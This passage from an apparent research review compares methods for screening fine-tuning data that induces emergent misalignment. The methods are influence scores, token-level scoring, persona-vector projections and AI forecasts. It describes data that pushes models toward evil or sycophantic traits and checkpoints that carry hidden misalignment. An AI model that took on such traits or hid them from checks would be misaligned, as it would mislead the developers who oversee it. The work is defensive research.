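A developer could also deliberately misalign a separate model, or download a misaligned one, and use it to score new datasets. This reference model supplies both the weights and the harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.604 and 0.865 with two such models, which had already been trained on the insecure examples they ranked.

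A developer's new data would be unfamiliar to the reference model, so some of the signal might disappear. The signal might also be limited to the kind of data that misaligned the model. However, Soligo and others, cited by Reddy and colleagues, found that models misaligned on different data converge on a shared internal direction for misalignment, which is one reason to hope the signal extends to other kinds of data.

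Scoring insecure code with a model misaligned by medical advice would test whether the method works across domains. If it does, one misaligned model could screen many datasets with much less compute than a pilot run for each. The harmful answers should come from the reference model, since Qwen's AUC fell to 0.247 when it used Mistral's answers.

### Smaller scorers and scores for single tokens

Scores from a small or different model save compute, and SafeTulu shows that they can work for general safety. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that such scores can also work for toxic text, but only after changing how they computed and used them.

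The researchers first used standard influence functions. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored each training example's influence with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch. The model's own completions were too rarely toxic to make good targets for the scoring, so they used toxic completions from a public benchmark.

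Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to common tokens, such as punctuation or "the", which gave many documents high scores but have nothing to do with toxicity. They also say the documents were long and mostly harmless, so a single score could miss a short toxic passage.

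Their revised score subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic completions and applies to one token at a time. For token $j$ of document $i$, it is

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} \tilde H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\theta, x_{ij})$$

where $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and non-toxic completions, and $\tilde H$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian. The method ranks documents by how many tokens score in the top 1% and by the sum of those tokens' scores. It then works down the ranking, selecting those tokens and their immediate neighbours, until it has 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting them, it trains the model to make them less likely.

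For Pythia-1B, IF-Guide reduced the worst toxicity score among 25 completions, averaged over prompts, from 0.585 to 0.118. Using the toxicity classifier that graded the results to remove documents reduced it only to 0.375. However, IF-Guide changes the training objective as well as the score, so this comparison can't show how much token scores would improve a plain filter.

Scoring the data with a model other than the target made little difference, changing this toxicity measure by at most 0.044. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with Llama 3.2 1B on one H100, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and other speed-ups.

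Coalson and colleagues did not test emergent misalignment, where scores transfer less well between models. Token scores might still suit insecure code. In the allow-list example, the flaw is one unescaped dot in otherwise ordinary code, and averaging the gradient over the whole answer gives that dot very little weight. A score based on the first ten tokens, like He and colleagues', would probably miss it.

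### Persona vectors and the projection difference

Some screens use the starting model's activations instead of gradients. Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one of them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction $v$ in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. To screen an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer has the starting model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt and computes the projection difference:

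$$P(x, y) = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations at one layer. A high value means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would.

Kowal and colleagues also test a simpler version, the vector filter, which leaves out the model's own answer. Suppose two training answers both have a projection of 2.0, while the model's own answers have projections of 0.5 and 1.9. The vector filter scores both examples 2.0, while the projection difference subtracts the projections of the model's own answers and scores them 1.5 and 0.1. The second example scores lower because training on something the model already tends to write should change it less.

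These screens assume that $v$ still represents the trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this by showing that persona vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the model after post-training. This finding doesn't establish that datasets that cause misalignment will have high projections along $v$.

### From an influence score to a projection

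Kowal and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* that the projection difference is a first-order approximation of an influence score. They start from the effect of training on $z$ on the trait's activation for a test question $x_{\text{test}}$. Leaving out the Hessian, the effect of a small gradient step is proportional to

$$-\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z) = -v^{\top} \underbrace{J_{\text{test}} J_z^{\top}}_{M} \, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

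Each $J$ is a matrix that describes how the activations change with the weights, and $\nabla_a \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The equality follows from the chain rule. Kowal and colleagues then replace $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a \ell(z)$. They next replace the negative gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference, up to a constant.

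Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix is the doubtful step for emergent misalignment. $M$ describes how a change made by training on one text carries over to another. Without it, the formula no longer depends on the test question, and a push towards evil on the training text counts as the same push on every other text. But a developer needs to know whether training on code affects answers to unrelated questions. The approximation is more plausible when the training answers already show the trait.

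### How well activation screens work

The retraining results fit this reading. Kowal and colleagues compared these screens with gradient scores computed on the trained models, using those models' most evil or sycophantic answers as test cases.

For the evil trait in Qwen, both activation screens beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, but not on faulty maths, which does not resemble evil. For sycophancy in the same model, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because the starting model was already somewhat sycophantic.

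| Method | Weights it uses | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Starting model | 57 |
| Projection difference | Starting model | 142 |
| Influence function | Finished model | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Finished model | 1,170 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include inverting the Hessian. At these rates, a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would take about 15 hours with the vector filter and more than 12 days with influence functions. Gradient scoring can be faster. SafeTulu's took about 31 GPU-seconds per 1,000 examples, with a much smaller model and no Hessian.

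The vector filter also worked on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Base on OASST1, a public set of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score but an evil score of 0.8.

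A persona screen can only find traits that the developer has thought to include. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of training text that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways, measuring eight traits on the starting model, Qwen3.6-27B. Only sycophancy separated the two kinds on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected the misalignment or just the way the texts were written. If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps would correspond to AUCs of only about 0.57 to 0.65.

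Xiao and Aranguri automatically group the changes in a model's behaviour and then trace each group to training data, so they don't have to choose traits in advance. This can uncover failures that nobody expected, but it requires a finished model to compare with the starting one.

### Having an AI read the data

A developer can also forecast the effect of the whole dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, an AI auditor reads 100–200 examples and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. The report is then read again to rate how strongly the data pushes towards a given failure, such as deception, and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines the two ratings with how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the starting model already shows it.

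The forecaster reached an AUC of 0.801 on models and datasets not used to develop it. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast reached 0.48 to 0.65. The forecaster's AUC isn't comparable with those for code examples, because it measures the ranking of combinations of model, dataset and failure instead of individual examples. Some of it also comes from information about which failures are common.

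The evidence for using the forecasts to choose examples is weaker. Filtering UltraChat, a public chat dataset, reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions compared with no filtering, but results were mixed compared with randomly deleting the same amount of data. In a test with open-ended conversations, the gain over no filtering was within the error bars. The forecaster may therefore be more useful for deciding which datasets need a pilot run than for cleaning them.

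### Choosing between the options

| Option | What the developer needs | Evidence on emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the starting model | Harmful answers from elsewhere | AUCs of 0.43 and 0.55 on insecure code, with no retraining test |
| Short warm-up run | A sample large enough to cause misalignment | No direct test |
| Full pilot run | A complete training run and its misaligned answers | Removing high-scoring bad advice reduced misalignment |
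| Misaligned reference model | A published or purpose-trained model | AUCs of 0.60 and 0.87, on data the models had partly trained on |
| Smaller or different model | A scorer that suits the target behaviour | Somewhat useful on bad advice, but usually worse than the model's own scores |
| Activation screen | Traits chosen in advance | Good when the data resembles the trait, unreliable on faulty maths |
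| AI forecast | A list of possible failures | Better than chance for whole datasets, unclear for single examples |

For a large mixture where the main worry is jailbreaks, starting-model gradients are a reasonable choice, since retraining results support SafeTulu. For a small, narrow dataset, I would run a pilot, because it takes little compute and emergent misalignment is the more likely danger. I would also run an AI judge on either, since one removed all the misalignment in the financial-advice mixture that Rosser and Lee used as a control.

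### What a low score on the starting model means

A low score is some evidence that an example does not directly push the starting model towards the target answers. The example could still do so later in training, or push the model towards a behaviour that the target set doesn't cover.

Under the bell-curve model, a low score can be weak evidence that an example is harmless. In the dataset where 10% of the examples are bad, about 0.5% of the lowest-scoring fifth is bad at an AUC of 0.865, and 8% is bad at 0.552. At 0.431 the figure is 13%, so a developer who approved low-scoring data without further checks would be approving examples that are more likely than average to be harmful.

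The developer won't usually know the score's AUC on a new dataset, but can estimate it without training. One way is to score 200 known bad examples and 200 matched good ones alongside the real data, and keep these 400 examples out of any training. With samples of this size, an AUC near chance has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.65 would be clearly better than chance and 0.53 would not. The estimate covers only the kind of bad data the developer included, so a high AUC on insecure code would be little evidence that the score can detect wrong medical advice.

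### Checks to add during training

Early scores can miss harmful data, so the developer should test the model's behaviour at frequent checkpoints, especially early in training. The tests should include ordinary free-form questions, questions worded like the training prompts, and system prompts that invite bad behaviour. The last two can reveal misalignment that doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions.

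The developer could also check gradients during training by scoring the same random 1,000 examples at each checkpoint, against the same target set, and comparing each ranking with the one from the starting model. If the rankings stay close, the later gradients give little reason to revise the filter, though both rankings could still be wrong. If they diverge, it would be worth pausing training to rescore the whole dataset.

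If misaligned answers do appear, the developer can use them as targets and score the data at that checkpoint. The next run should begin from the starting model. Continuing from an earlier checkpoint that seemed safe would be riskier. Schreiber and Goldstein found that such a checkpoint can already have much of the misalignment in hidden form.
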